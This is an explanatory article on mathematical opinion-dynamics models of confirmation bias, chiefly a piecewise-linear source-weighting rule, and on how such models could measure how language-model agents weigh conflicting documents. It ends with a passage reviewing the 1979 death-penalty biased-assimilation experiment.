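# Piecewise-linear confirmation-bias models and how language-model agents weigh conflicting evidence

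## Opinion models and what counts as a language model's belief

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, and it also appears in models of opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how people influence one another's opinions. Researchers now apply formulas from that field to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which often have to answer from documents that contradict each other.

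Suppose a user asks a language-model assistant whether a four-day working week raises productivity. The assistant says yes, with 80% confidence. The user then pastes in two studies of similar size and quality, one that found a gain and one that found a loss, and asks again. The studies are now part of the model's context, which is all the text it works from when it answers, including documents, messages and its own earlier replies. The model's prior is its first answer, together with its confidence in that answer. If the second answer relies more on the study that found a gain, the assistant may have given the other study less weight because it contradicted the prior. Or it may have found a flaw in that study's method that it would have counted just as heavily against a study on the other side.

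### Opinions as weighted averages

Opinion models represent how far an agent supports a claim with an opinion value, usually a number from 0 to 1. Suppose an assistant starts at 0.8 and reads a favourable study with a value of 1 and a contrary study with a value of 0. Distance is the absolute difference between the agent's value and the source's, so the assistant is 0.2 from the favourable study and 0.8 from the contrary one. The agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its old opinion and its sources' values. A source weight is the fraction of the total weight given to one source.

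If the assistant keeps 60% of its old opinion and gives each study 20%, it ends at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68. The studies had equal weight, yet the contrary one moved the opinion four times as far (down 0.16, against up 0.04), simply because it started four times further away. So displacement, which is how far an opinion moves towards a source after one exposure, is a poor stand-in for weight unless one also knows where the opinion began. By the same arithmetic, an assistant that stays put at 0.8 has either ignored both studies or given the favourable one four times the weight. (Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives that assistant a clean bill of health: two equally strong studies on opposite sides cancel out, and 0.8 is the correct answer.)

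Three versions of the averaging recur in the literature that Starnini, Baumann and colleagues review in *Opinion dynamics* (2026). The simplest, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, just repeats it across a network:

$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion at step $t$, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ puts on $j$'s opinion. Each agent's weights add up to one. In the DeGroot model, all agents end up with the same opinion if any two of them can influence each other, directly or through others.

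Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness in 1990:

$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t)+(1-\lambda_i)\,u_i$$

The new term $u_i$ is the agent's innate opinion, a fixed value that keeps pulling the agent back, and $\lambda_i$ is its susceptibility to everyone else. The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts that disagreement can last forever, even in a well-connected network. If the assistant has an innate opinion of 0.8 and a susceptibility of 0.5, the two studies lower its opinion only to 0.74. Repeated exposure never lowers it below about 0.71, whereas plain averaging would eventually bring it to 0.5.

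In bounded-confidence models, sources beyond a threshold distance $\epsilon$ have no influence at all. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's version from 2002 has each agent take the plain average of every opinion within reach, its own included:

$$x_i(t+1)=\frac{1}{|I_i|}\sum_{j\in I_i}x_j(t),\qquad I_i=\{\,j:|x_i(t)-x_j(t)|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

The bounded-confidence model, in which agents average only the opinions within a threshold distance of their own, predicts consensus when the threshold is wide and separate camps that ignore one another when it is narrow. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, an assistant weighing balanced evidence can leave the contrary study out of its average, so its opinion rises to 0.9 and it becomes more confident. *Impact of Confirmation Bias on Competitive Information Spread in Social Networks* (Mao, Akyol and Hovakimyan) replaces the sharp cut-off with a piecewise-linear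 rule, under which the weight given to information falls in a straight line as its distance from the current opinion grows.

Some language models follow these opinion models when they talk to each other. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents running on DeepSeek V3 followed the DeGroot formula almost perfectly, while Mistral Large agents gave the worst fit and probably combine their peers' messages in some other way. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports that groups of agents usually reached agreement, but the opinion they agreed on barely depended on where they had started. A DeGroot consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions, so it has to depend on them. Smooth convergence therefore does not show that agents are averaging their opinions.

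### Seeking, interpreting and weighing

The phrase "confirmation bias" covers several behaviours that can occur separately. The standard review, *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), defined it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to existing beliefs. More recent definitions, such as the one in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, add the weighting of evidence. For example, an assistant that favours a four-day week shows bias in seeking if it searches for the benefits and never for the drawbacks. It shows bias in interpreting if it takes an ambiguous productivity figure as a gain. It shows bias in weighing if it correctly summarises a supporting study and an opposing one, finds nothing wrong with either, and still gives the opposing one less weight.

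Weighing is the easiest of these to quantify. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* describes tasks in which people saw some evidence, made a two-way choice (whether a set of numbers averaged above or below 50, for example), saw more evidence and then gave an estimate. They did not choose which evidence they saw. The researchers fitted one weight to later evidence that agreed with the choice and another to later evidence that contradicted it. The difference between the two weights is the bias, which is very close to what an opinion model needs.

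Other papers do not separate seeking evidence from weighting it. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* defines confirmation bias as a tendency to "seek out or overweight" agreeing evidence. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* sets out to measure how people weight evidence, but its task tests how they seek it, by having participants choose which questions to ask an interviewee who may or may not be an extrovert.

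Opinion models usually represent all of confirmation bias with one number. Mao and colleagues define it as a way of acquiring or processing information, but model it with a single source weight. They concede that their function is closer to those used for homophily, people's preference for the company of similar people. Starnini and colleagues likewise group confirmation bias and homophily under "similarity bias", along with biased assimilation, the part of confirmation bias that concerns evaluation, which psychologists demonstrated in 1979 with mixed evidence on the death penalty. Combining these effects may do little harm if the only question is whether a population will polarise. It does more harm with a language model, because one piece of software often selects the documents and another reads them, and correcting how documents are read doesn't correct how they are selected. Probine,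 Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, separate selection from weighting by holding exposure comparable, so "homophily" in their fitted models can only mean extra weight on like-minded messages.

### Reading an opinion off a language model

None of these formulas can run without an opinion value, and a language model does not come with one. It produces text a token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), computing a probability for every possible next token. Researchers have taken at least four things as its opinion:

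- the probabilities it assigns to the tokens for "yes" and "no", or for lettered options, or else the share of each answer when they put the same question many times;
- a confidence that it states, either as a percentage or through a hedge such as "probably";
- a rating on a scale, typically from 1 to 5;
- the stance of a paragraph that it writes, which a person or another program then scores. Probine and colleagues, for instance, measure how similar a post is to a text in favour of the claim and subtract its similarity to a text against.

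A model's token probabilities and the percentages it writes out can put it on different sides of a question. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical member of a national group. They compared the option with the highest token probability with the option that got the highest percentage when the model wrote out percentages for the whole group. The two differed on 37% of questions. With no group in the prompt, they differed on 32% to 44%, depending on the model. Token probabilities were concentrated on one or two options, while the written percentages were even more spread out than real people's answers.

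That difference in shape matters for any rule based on distance. If the assistant in the opening case states 80% but its token probability for "yes" is 0.99, the favourable study is 0.2 away from the stated opinion but only 0.01 away from the token probability. If the token probability is taken as the opinion, the study can barely raise it, whatever the study's weight. The same behaviour would therefore yield different estimates of bias depending on which measure is used.

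Free text can also distort the measurement of a model's beliefs. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) had models judge the same scenarios once as a 1–5 rating and once as a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 then scored on the same scale. The two matched well for Qwen 2.5 72B but differed for Llama 3.3 70B in every language tested. The scoring may explain some of the gap, since two human annotators gave identical scores to only 56% of a sample of paragraphs, though they were within one point of each other on 95%. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests the step from number to text directly by giving agents a numerical belief to express in words. GPT models exaggerated beliefs in both directions, Llama shifted them all downwards, and Claude exaggerated the negative ones. When the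 experimenters set agents to different degrees of stubbornness and estimated these settings from the conversation, the estimates were in the correct order for all four models but were too small. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than absolute weights when text is the only evidence.

One way to compare these readings of a model's belief is to test their calibration. Among answers that a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) applied this test to 23 variants of open models, none larger than 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities did best, followed by the frequency of answers over ten repeats, then hedges, and finally stated percentages, which were often 25, 50 or 75. Hedges beat token probabilities in free text,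 where token probabilities reflect how fluent a sentence is as much as whether it is true. Earlier comparisons also produced conflicting results, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the best reading can depend on how one measures, even for identical answers. Calibration tests a reading against the truth, so a badly calibrated reading could still accurately indicate what the model will do.

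Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested that instead. They took 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social-science experiments. They asked a model 16 questions about each case, including requests for a probability, a rating, and a series of decisions and bets. Then they checked whether one hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the others. It could for the most capable models, and a single stated probability captured over 90% of the hidden number's predictive power. Weaker models were less coherent. They often acted only at a higher level of certainty when the prompt described the action as a bet, although the payoffs were the same.

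This helps explain the disagreements above, many of which come from small or older models, but it probably does not explain all of them. On three other opinion surveys, Liu and colleagues added models including GPT-4.1 and the recent DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the two favourites still differed on about 28% of questions. Those surveys ask about values and tastes, while Smolin and Wilder's cases all have a right answer. Agreement is not rare, either. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that one small model's option probabilities closely matched its choices over 100 runs, but there both readings recorded the choice of an option. Overall, a stated probability is a reasonable opinion value for a strong model on a factual claim, but it is wise to take at least two readings for a contested value judgement.

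Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate stretches of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability repeatedly after each. Differences between the stretches of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. So a model may have only a loose opinion about a case until it writes something down in a particular conversation, which makes the opinion firmer. An experimenter who asks for a probability once before showing the model documents and once after can easily mistake that variation for an effect of the documents.

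### Assistants, searchers and role-players

Confirmation bias is easiest to isolate in a default assistant that answers from documents. Somebody else chose the documents, so the model did not seek out evidence for its own view, and any bias must lie in how it interprets or weighs them. Its prior is the answer it gives without the documents.

An agent that runs its own searches can go wrong before it weighs any evidence. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* summarises research on people who look things up online, which finds bias both in which results they open and in how they read them. A software agent also words the query and decides when to stop searching. If its answer is one-sided, we need the record of its searches to tell whether it weighed the evidence badly or never found evidence for the other side.

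Most simulations of public opinion tell a model to play a person with a particular view, which makes the model's own beliefs harder to measure. Probine and colleagues assign each agent one of five starting positions, in words such as "opposed" or "skeptical". Samway and colleagues shifted models' scores substantially by casting them as staunch defenders of individual rights or of government authority. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) warns that a low belief report may come from the role under which the model answered, and so scores answers again outside that context. A model that plays a stubborn voter and dismisses a contrary study may only be playing its part well. But *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) describes work by Chuang and colleagues (2023), who found that simulated people drifted towards accurate information and consensus whatever character they had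 to play. A role-player that moves towards a contrary document's position may have weighed the document fairly, or may have dropped the role and returned to the view it had from training.

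## The piecewise-linear weighting rule and what it predicts

Mao and colleagues designed their rule for a network of people who listen to one another and to two rival information sources, one pushing opinion towards 1 and the other towards 0. Without the other people, a single agent hears one source in favour and one against, which is very close to the assistant's situation with its two studies. This case is easy to solve by hand. In the solution, balanced evidence always makes the agent more moderate or leaves its opinion unchanged, which is a little surprising for a model of confirmation bias.

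### The formula, term by term

Each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its innate opinion, its neighbours' opinions and the positions of the two sources:

$$x_i(t+1)=\alpha_i\,s_i+\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)+\overline{w}_i\,h+\underline{w}_i\,g$$

Here $s_i$ is the innate opinion, $w_{ij}$ is the weight agent $i$ gives to neighbour $j$, and $h$ and $g$ are the positions of the high and the low source. The source weights carry the bias:

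$$\overline{w}_i=\beta-\gamma\,|x_i(t)-h|,\qquad \underline{w}_i=\beta-\gamma\,|x_i(t)-g|$$

$\beta$ is the weight a source gets from an agent that agrees with it exactly, and $\gamma$ is the weight it loses per unit of distance. With $\gamma=0$ there is no bias. The rule is piecewise linear because distance is an absolute value, so a source's weight, plotted against the agent's opinion, follows two straight lines that meet in a peak at the source's position.

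Mao and colleagues keep the weights between neighbours fixed because, they argue, influence between people rests on trust, which changes slowly, while a source's influence depends on what the listener currently thinks. A friend who holds the opposite view therefore keeps full weight, while a newspaper with that opposing view loses some weight.

Whatever weight the neighbours and sources do not use goes to the innate opinion:

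$$\alpha_i=1-\sum_j w_{ij}-\overline{w}_i-\underline{w}_i$$

Through this "resistance" term, any weight that a distant source loses goes to the agent's innate opinion, and none goes to the friendlier source. Bias in this model therefore makes an agent more stubborn without making it more eager to follow its own side.

The agent's current opinion has no term of its own because the model does not allow an agent to listen to itself. The current opinion matters only through the two distances.

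Two conditions limit $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The first is $\beta\ge\gamma\ge 0$, which guarantees that no source weight is negative, because distances on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1. The second is that the weight remaining after the neighbours' share must be at least $2\beta$ and at least $4\gamma$. The $2\beta$ bound keeps the innate opinion's share from going below zero, and the proof that opinions converge uses the $4\gamma$ bound. A third condition concerns the shape of the network and does not restrict a lone agent. For an agent without neighbours, $\beta$ can therefore be at most 0.5 and $\gamma$ at most 0.25.

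The 2 in $2\beta$ is the number of sources. An agent that reads ten documents instead of two would need a $\beta$ of 0.1 or less, so $\beta$ cannot be a fixed trait of the agent.

The rule uses a straight line for mathematical convenience. Mao and colleagues note that the sharp cut-off in bounded-confidence models makes it hard to work out where opinions end up, whereas the continuous rule gives an exact formula for the resting point. More generally, Mao, Bolouki and Akyol (2018), in *Spread of Information with Confirmation Bias in Cyber-Social Networks*, allow any weight that falls strictly with distance and stays between 0 and 1, and give a logarithm and a sine curve as examples. They also describe the bias as partly a matter of which news agencies a person hears from, and cite the personalised feeds of Facebook and Twitter as a motivation. The slope $\gamma$ thus represents both how a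 person chooses sources and how they weigh them.

The later paper, which concedes the likeness to homophily, says that the function describes confirmation bias "to some extent".

### Two opposed studies

Give the assistant an innate opinion of 0.8, which is also its current opinion, and put the favourable study at 1 and the contrary one at 0. Let $\beta=0.4$ and $\gamma=0.2$, which satisfies both conditions. The weights are

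$$\overline{w}=0.4-0.2\times0.2=0.36,\qquad \underline{w}=0.4-0.2\times0.8=0.24$$

The remaining 0.40 goes to the innate opinion, and the next opinion is $0.40\times0.8+0.36\times1+0.24\times0=0.68$.

Plain averaging also gave 0.68 earlier. One agent weights the study that agrees with it three to two over the other study, while the other agent weights both equally, so we can't distinguish the two agents from a single reading taken after they see the evidence.

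They separate if the exposure continues. The plain averager drifts to 0.5. The biased agent goes to 0.656, then 0.651, and comes to rest at 0.65. To see why, note that the two distances always add up to 1 when the sources stand at the ends of the scale. The source weights then add up to $2\beta-\gamma$ whatever the agent thinks, and the update reduces to

$$x(t+1)=(1-2\beta+\gamma)\,s+\beta-\gamma+\gamma\,x(t)$$

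Setting $x(t+1)=x(t)=x^*$ and subtracting $s$ gives

$$x^*-s=\frac{(\beta-\gamma)(1-2s)}{1-\gamma}$$

For the agent in the worked example, this is $0.2\times(-0.6)/0.8=-0.15$, so its opinion settles at 0.65. Without bias ($\gamma=0$) it would settle at 0.56, so the bias keeps the agent 0.09 closer to its innate opinion.

The sign of the formula matters more than the numbers. The first factor is never negative, because $\beta$ is at least $\gamma$. The second is negative for an agent with an innate opinion above 0.5 and positive for one below. Balanced evidence therefore moves the agent from $s$ towards the middle, or leaves it at $s$ if $\beta=\gamma$. It never makes the agent's opinion more extreme than $s$, and it cannot carry the agent across the middle, because $2\beta$ is at most 1. Two agents with innate opinions of 0.8 and 0.2 end up closer together, at 0.65 and 0.35. The rule therefore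 cannot produce attitude polarization, the finding in people that made biased assimilation famous.

The same holds if the sources are less extreme. With the innate opinion somewhere between them, the shift becomes

$$x^*-s=\frac{\bigl(\beta-\gamma(h-g)\bigr)(h+g-2s)}{1-\gamma(h-g)}$$

and the agent moves towards the midpoint of the two sources, if it moves at all.

An agent's return toward its innate opinion could be mistaken for polarization, though. Suppose an earlier conversation has talked the agent down to 0.5 and it then reads the two studies. Its next opinion is 0.62. The pull of the innate opinion causes this rise, and the studies make it smaller, but an observer who knows only the opinions before and after would think balanced evidence had made a neutral agent partisan. An agent talked down to 0.1 would change even more, rising from 0.1 to 0.54 in one step.

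### One source at a time

With a single source, the innate opinion gives up exactly the weight that the source takes. An agent that starts at its innate opinion and meets one source at distance $d$ therefore moves by weight times distance:

$$\text{displacement}=(\beta-\gamma d)\,d$$

The weight falls as the source gets further away, but there is also more ground to cover. The two effects balance at

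$$d=\frac{\beta}{2\gamma}$$

and since $\beta$ is at least $\gamma$, this peak never lies below half the scale. If $\gamma$ is less than half of $\beta$, the peak lies off the scale altogether and displacement rises all the way to the end.

| Parameters | $d=0.25$ | $d=0.5$ | $d=0.75$ | $d=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0.4$, $\gamma=0$ | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| $\beta=0.4$, $\gamma=0.2$ | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.188 | 0.200 |
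| $\beta=0.2$, $\gamma=0.2$ | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.000 |

The middle row shows the agent from the worked example. The most contrary source moves it the most, even though the agent is biased. Larger shifts from more distant sources therefore don't rule out a weight that falls with distance. An experimenter can check for a falling weight by plotting displacement divided by distance, which under this rule is a straight line that starts at $\beta$ and has slope $-\gamma$.

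An agent that starts at 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from a source, so its displacement can only rise with distance, whatever its parameters. The falling part of the curve can be observed only in agents that start near one end of the scale.

The peak gives sources a reason to moderate their message. With the bottom row's parameters, a source at 0 moves an agent at 0.8 by 0.032, while a source at 0.3 moves it by 0.050. If a language model followed the rule with $\gamma$ close to $\beta$, a mildly critical document would shift a confident model further than a damning one would. Mao and colleagues analyse two sources competing for influence in a network of 21 people. Without bias, both sources do best at their extremes. In one case, where nearly everyone has an innate opinion of 0.75 and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.06, the low source does best by moving up to 0.2, while the high source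 stays at 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.048, the low source moves only to about 0.1. Mao and colleagues also prove that bias never draws both sources towards the centre at once.

Mao and Akyol (2019) show in *On Inference of Network Topology and Confirmation Bias in Cyber-Social Networks* that, under certain conditions, an observer can recover $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from opinions alone if the observer controls the sources and sets them all to 0. For a lone agent, two consecutive updates are enough. The agent in the worked example goes from 0.8 to 0.608 and then to 0.577. Dividing each new opinion by the innate opinion of 0.8 gives 0.76 and 0.7216, which differ by 0.0384. The opinions before the two updates differ by 0.192. Dividing the first difference by the second gives $\gamma=0.2$, and $\beta$ can then be calculated. An agent that always gave the source a weight of 0.24 would have gone to 0.608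 and stayed there.

In that example, the bias appears only as a gap of 0.03 on the second reading. A model that gives its confidence only as 25, 50 or 75% could not show a gap that small, and ordinary variation between runs could hide it. The method also fails for an agent that starts at 0, because it already agrees with the source and so does not move. *Social System Inference from Noisy Observations* (Mao, Hovakimyan and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to noisy data, adds a separate novelty bias, and tests it on the ideological positions of US senators.

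### What happens if a source can lose all its weight

The behaviour above depends on $\beta$ being at least $\gamma$. Suppose the bias is steeper, with $\beta=0.4$ and $\gamma=0.8$. The contrary study, at distance 0.8, would get a weight of $0.4-0.64=-0.24$. A negative weight moves the agent away from the source, an effect called backfire. Here the agent would move to 1.04, beyond the end of the scale.

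An obvious repair is to clip the weight at zero:

$$w=\max(0,\;\beta-\gamma d)$$

Mao and colleagues do not do this, so a source loses all influence at a distance of $\beta/\gamma$, which is 0.5 in this example. Displacement is zero from there onwards and peaks at half that distance, 0.25, so the peak is no longer confined to the upper half of the scale.

Clipping also changes how agents respond to balanced evidence. The agent at 0.8 gives the favourable study a weight of 0.24 and the contrary study zero, so it moves first to 0.848 and eventually settles at about 0.857. An agent at 0.2 does the reverse and settles at 0.143, so the gap between them grows from 0.6 to 0.71. A distance-based weight can therefore polarize agents if it falls steeply enough to give one side's evidence zero weight, but the published conditions exclude slopes that steep. Neither the original rule nor the clipped one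 allows backfire, so a language model that moved away from a contrary document would contradict both.

### A rule built to polarize

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, wanted a model in which opinions grow further apart. They proved that plain repeated averaging never increases disagreement between neighbours, however strongly people prefer to associate with others like themselves, so they changed how an agent takes in the opinions it hears.

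Their rule splits every source into support for 1 and support for 0. A source at 0.6 supplies 0.6 of the one and 0.4 of the other. The agent then multiplies the support for 1 by $x^b$ and the support for 0 by $(1-x)^b$, where $x$ is its own opinion and $b$ is a bias exponent. For a single agent whose sources have an average position $m$ and a total weight of 1, the update is

$$x(t+1)=\frac{w\,x+x^b\,m}{w+x^b\,m+(1-x)^b\,(1-m)}$$

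with $w$ the weight on the agent's old opinion. At $b=0$ both multipliers equal one and the formula is plain averaging.

For the same assistant, $m=0.5$ (one study at 1, one at 0) and $w=1.5$, which reproduces the earlier 60% weight on the old opinion. With $b=0$, the next opinion is 0.68, as before. With $b=1$, it is $(1.2+0.4)/2=0.8$, so the opinion does not change. With $b=2$, it is $(1.2+0.32)/1.84=0.826$. After ten exposures the opinion reaches 0.975, and it continues toward 1.

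| Rule, for an agent at 0.8 with sources at 1 and 0 | After one exposure | After many |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging ($b=0$) | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Linear weight, $\beta=0.4$, $\gamma=0$ | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Linear weight, $\beta=0.4$, $\gamma=0.2$ | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Clipped linear weight, $\beta=0.4$, $\gamma=0.8$ | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Bias exponent $b=0.5$ | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Bias exponent $b=1$ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
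| Bias exponent $b=2$ | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Xia, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of a Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics Model with Biased Assimilation*, analyze this balanced case in general. For any $b$ above zero, an agent that leans one way ends each step further from the middle than it would by simply averaging. If $b$ is below 1, the agent still drifts to the middle, but more slowly. They call this weak bias, and it means that a model that moderates its view after mixed evidence may still be biased. They also show that if the members of a connected group all start close enough to the same extreme, they will push one another all the way to it, even without an opposing camp.

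For unbalanced evidence, Dandekar and colleagues give a threshold that decides the agent's fate. Setting $x(t+1)=x(t)$ and simplifying leaves

$$\left(\frac{\hat x}{1-\hat x}\right)^{1-b}=\frac{m}{1-m}$$

which agrees with their published expression for $\hat x$. When $b$ is above 1, an agent that starts above $\hat x$ goes to 1 and an agent that starts below it goes to 0. When $b$ is below 1, every agent with an opinion strictly between 0 and 1 settles at $\hat x$.

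They add that $\hat x$ approaches $m$ as $b$ approaches 1, but this does not follow. For $m=0.6$, the formula gives 0.98 at $b=0.9$ and 0.02 at $b=1.1$. $\hat x$ equals $m$ at $b=0$, where the agent simply averages. At $b=1$ exactly, any lean in the evidence moves the agent to the extreme it favours. The error does not affect the theorem, and the corrected version helps explain their main result on networks. They put two opposed groups on a network where people have more ties within their own group than across groups. At $b=1$ or above, the groups go to opposite extremes, because each agent's neighbours lean towards its side on balance. Below 1, the outcome depends on the ratio of within-group to cross-group ties. If people are four times as likely to have a tie within their group as across groups, values of $b$ from 0.4 up to 1 produce lasting disagreement and smaller values produce consensus.

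The word "bias" needs care here. Drop the weight on the old opinion ($w=0$), set $b=1$, and the update becomes

$$\frac{x(t+1)}{1-x(t+1)}=\frac{x(t)}{1-x(t)}\times\frac{m}{1-m}$$

This is Bayes' rule, with $m/(1-m)$ as the strength of the evidence. In that special case, an ideal observer (a calculated reasoner that updates by Bayes' rule from the same prior and stated reliability) shows what Xia and colleagues label intermediate bias. The exponent measures departure from averaging, and averaging is not the standard of good reasoning. The assistant that rightly stayed at 0.8 in the opening example has $b=1$.

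The two families of rules make different predictions when a source agrees with the agent. If an agent at 0.8 sees one source that is also at 0.8, the linear rule predicts no movement, however large the weight, because the distance between them is zero. The exponent rule with $b=1$ and the same $w$ of 1.5 predicts that the agent rises to 0.84, and any positive exponent gives some rise.

### A hump-shaped curve, and opinions with a width

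Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, replace the single number with a probability distribution. An agent assigns probability $p_k$ to each possible answer $k$, and a persuader assigns $q_k$. The agent first averages the two distributions into a blend $r_k$, keeping a share $\epsilon$ of its own. It then multiplies the result by its original probabilities, takes square roots and rescales so that everything adds up to one:

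$$r_k=(1-\epsilon)\,q_k+\epsilon\,p_k,\qquad p'_k=\frac{\sqrt{p_k\,r_k}}{\sum_l\sqrt{p_l\,r_l}}$$

The multiplication produces the confirmation bias. If the agent considers an answer impossible, no persuader can change that. The agent's opinion also stays the same when the persuader's opinion is identical to it or has no overlap with it. Between these extremes, the change in opinion rises with the discrepancy and then falls. The rule was built to match this pattern, which the paper reports from experiments on persuasion.

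The linear rule can also produce a hump, but only when $\gamma$ is more than half of $\beta$, and only in the upper half of the scale. In Allahverdyan and Galstyan's model, the position of the peak depends on how sure the agent is. With bell-shaped opinions, it typically falls between two and three standard deviations from the agent's favourite answer, so the peak comes at a shorter distance for a confident agent, whose distribution is narrow, than for a doubtful one. The linear rule does not take confidence into account, so an agent that says 0.8 on a hunch gives the next source the same weight as one that says 0.8 after reading fifty studies.

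The order of the studies also affects the result. If the assistant follows this rule with $\epsilon=0.5$ and reads the studies one after the other, it ends at 0.68 when the contrary study comes last and at 0.73 when the favourable study comes last. Allahverdyan and Galstyan report that the later of two evenly matched persuaders has the advantage whenever $\epsilon$ is below 1. They derive this for weak persuasion, with $\epsilon$ close to 1, and illustrate it with examples in other cases. This is hard to reconcile with the common view that confirmation bias favours whatever comes first. Values of $\epsilon$ above 1 produce both backfire and an advantage for the first persuader.

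### Several topics at once

People's opinions on different topics tend to be correlated. *Multidimensional Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (Abedinzadeh and Akyol, 2026) extends the linear rule to agents that hold several opinions, using a weighted average of the distances on each topic as the distance between an agent and a source. An agent can then give weight to a source on one topic because they agree on another.

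Even a small contribution from another topic's distance can shift opinions substantially. In one of their examples, two agents have an innate opinion of 0 on the first topic and the source stands at 1, with $\beta=\gamma=0.24$. If the source's weight on each topic depends only on the distance on that topic, its weight on the first topic is zero and both agents stay at 0. If 5% of the distance comes from the second topic, where one agent is halfway to the source, the weight becomes slightly positive. Each small shift then shortens the distance and raises the weight again, and solving their equations gives both agents an opinion of about 0.45 on the first topic. *A Multidimensional Opinion Evolution Model with Confirmation Bias*, by Abedinzadeh and Akyol, reported the same contrast in an earlier, 2023 version of the model.

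The extension keeps the original's most restrictive feature, which is that opinions converge on a single resting point from any starting point, as long as the weights do not change too steeply. In 500 simulated runs from random starts, opinions all ended in the same place. Under those conditions, opinions cannot cycle, and differences in starting opinions cannot produce separate camps. When Abedinzadeh and Akyol replace the straight line with a threshold in a small network, opinions cycle forever at some intermediate thresholds.

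They also apply the model to survey data on 41 teenage girls to find which message from a single source would reduce cannabis use the most. Without bias, the best message discourages alcohol, smoking and cannabis. With bias, the best message allows a little alcohol, and the predicted reduction shrinks from about 40% to 24%. They chose the parameters by rule of thumb and treat the percentages as illustrations, so the exercise tests the mathematics but not whether people's source weights actually fall linearly.

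### Assumptions to test on a language model

Applied to a language model, the rule makes at least eight separate claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

- A source's weight falls in a straight line with distance. Displacement divided by distance should fall steadily as sources move away from the model's prior. A flat line would mean constant weight, and a sudden drop would point to a threshold.
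- Nothing except distance affects the weight. Two documents equally far from the prior should count equally, whatever their quality, their stated author or the model's confidence in its first answer.
- No source has negative weight. Backfire would refute this directly.
- The agent returns to a fixed innate opinion. After the same evidence, a model should settle at the same place whatever opinion it expressed beforehand.
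- There is only one such anchor. Mao and Akyol set the innate opinion equal to the first one observed, which for a language model could be an opinion that the prompt assigned. Probine and colleagues instead fit separate weights for each agent's initial opinion and for a bias from training that all the agents share. The two choices predict different resting points whenever a prompt assigns a view that the model would not otherwise hold.
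- Sources add up. Each document's pull should depend on its own distance from the model's opinion and not on what the other documents say, so a second copy of a study should pull as hard as the first.
- Peers keep their weight. Messages from other agents should count the same however much they disagree, while documents lose weight with distance. Both reach a language model as text in its context, so any difference would have to come from how the text is labelled.
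- One slope covers choosing and weighing. If the same $\gamma$ governs both, a model that discounts contrary documents placed in front of it should avoid them to a matching degree when it runs its own searches.

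## What experiments on people found about biased assimilation

Most research on biased assimilation goes back to one experiment on the death penalty. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents the same two studies, one supporting each side. Each group thought the study it agreed with was the better one, which is biased assimilation. Each group also said afterwards that it held its original view more strongly, which is attitude polarization. Later researchers have reproduced biased assimilation many times, but whether they find polarization depends heavily on how they measure it.

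### The death-penalty experiment

Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the original experiment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. Its researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which study came first and which method went with which conclusion.

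For each study, students first read a card with only the result and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the method and its critics, rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote a short explanation, and rated their change of view again.

| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
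| How well done: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change after result only: study finding deterrence | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Reported change after result only: study finding none | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Reported change after full details: study finding deterrence | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Reported change after full details: study finding none | 0.7 | −0.8 |

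In the last four rows, positive numbers mean more support for the death penalty. Adding the last two rows gives the famous polarization, in which supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against.

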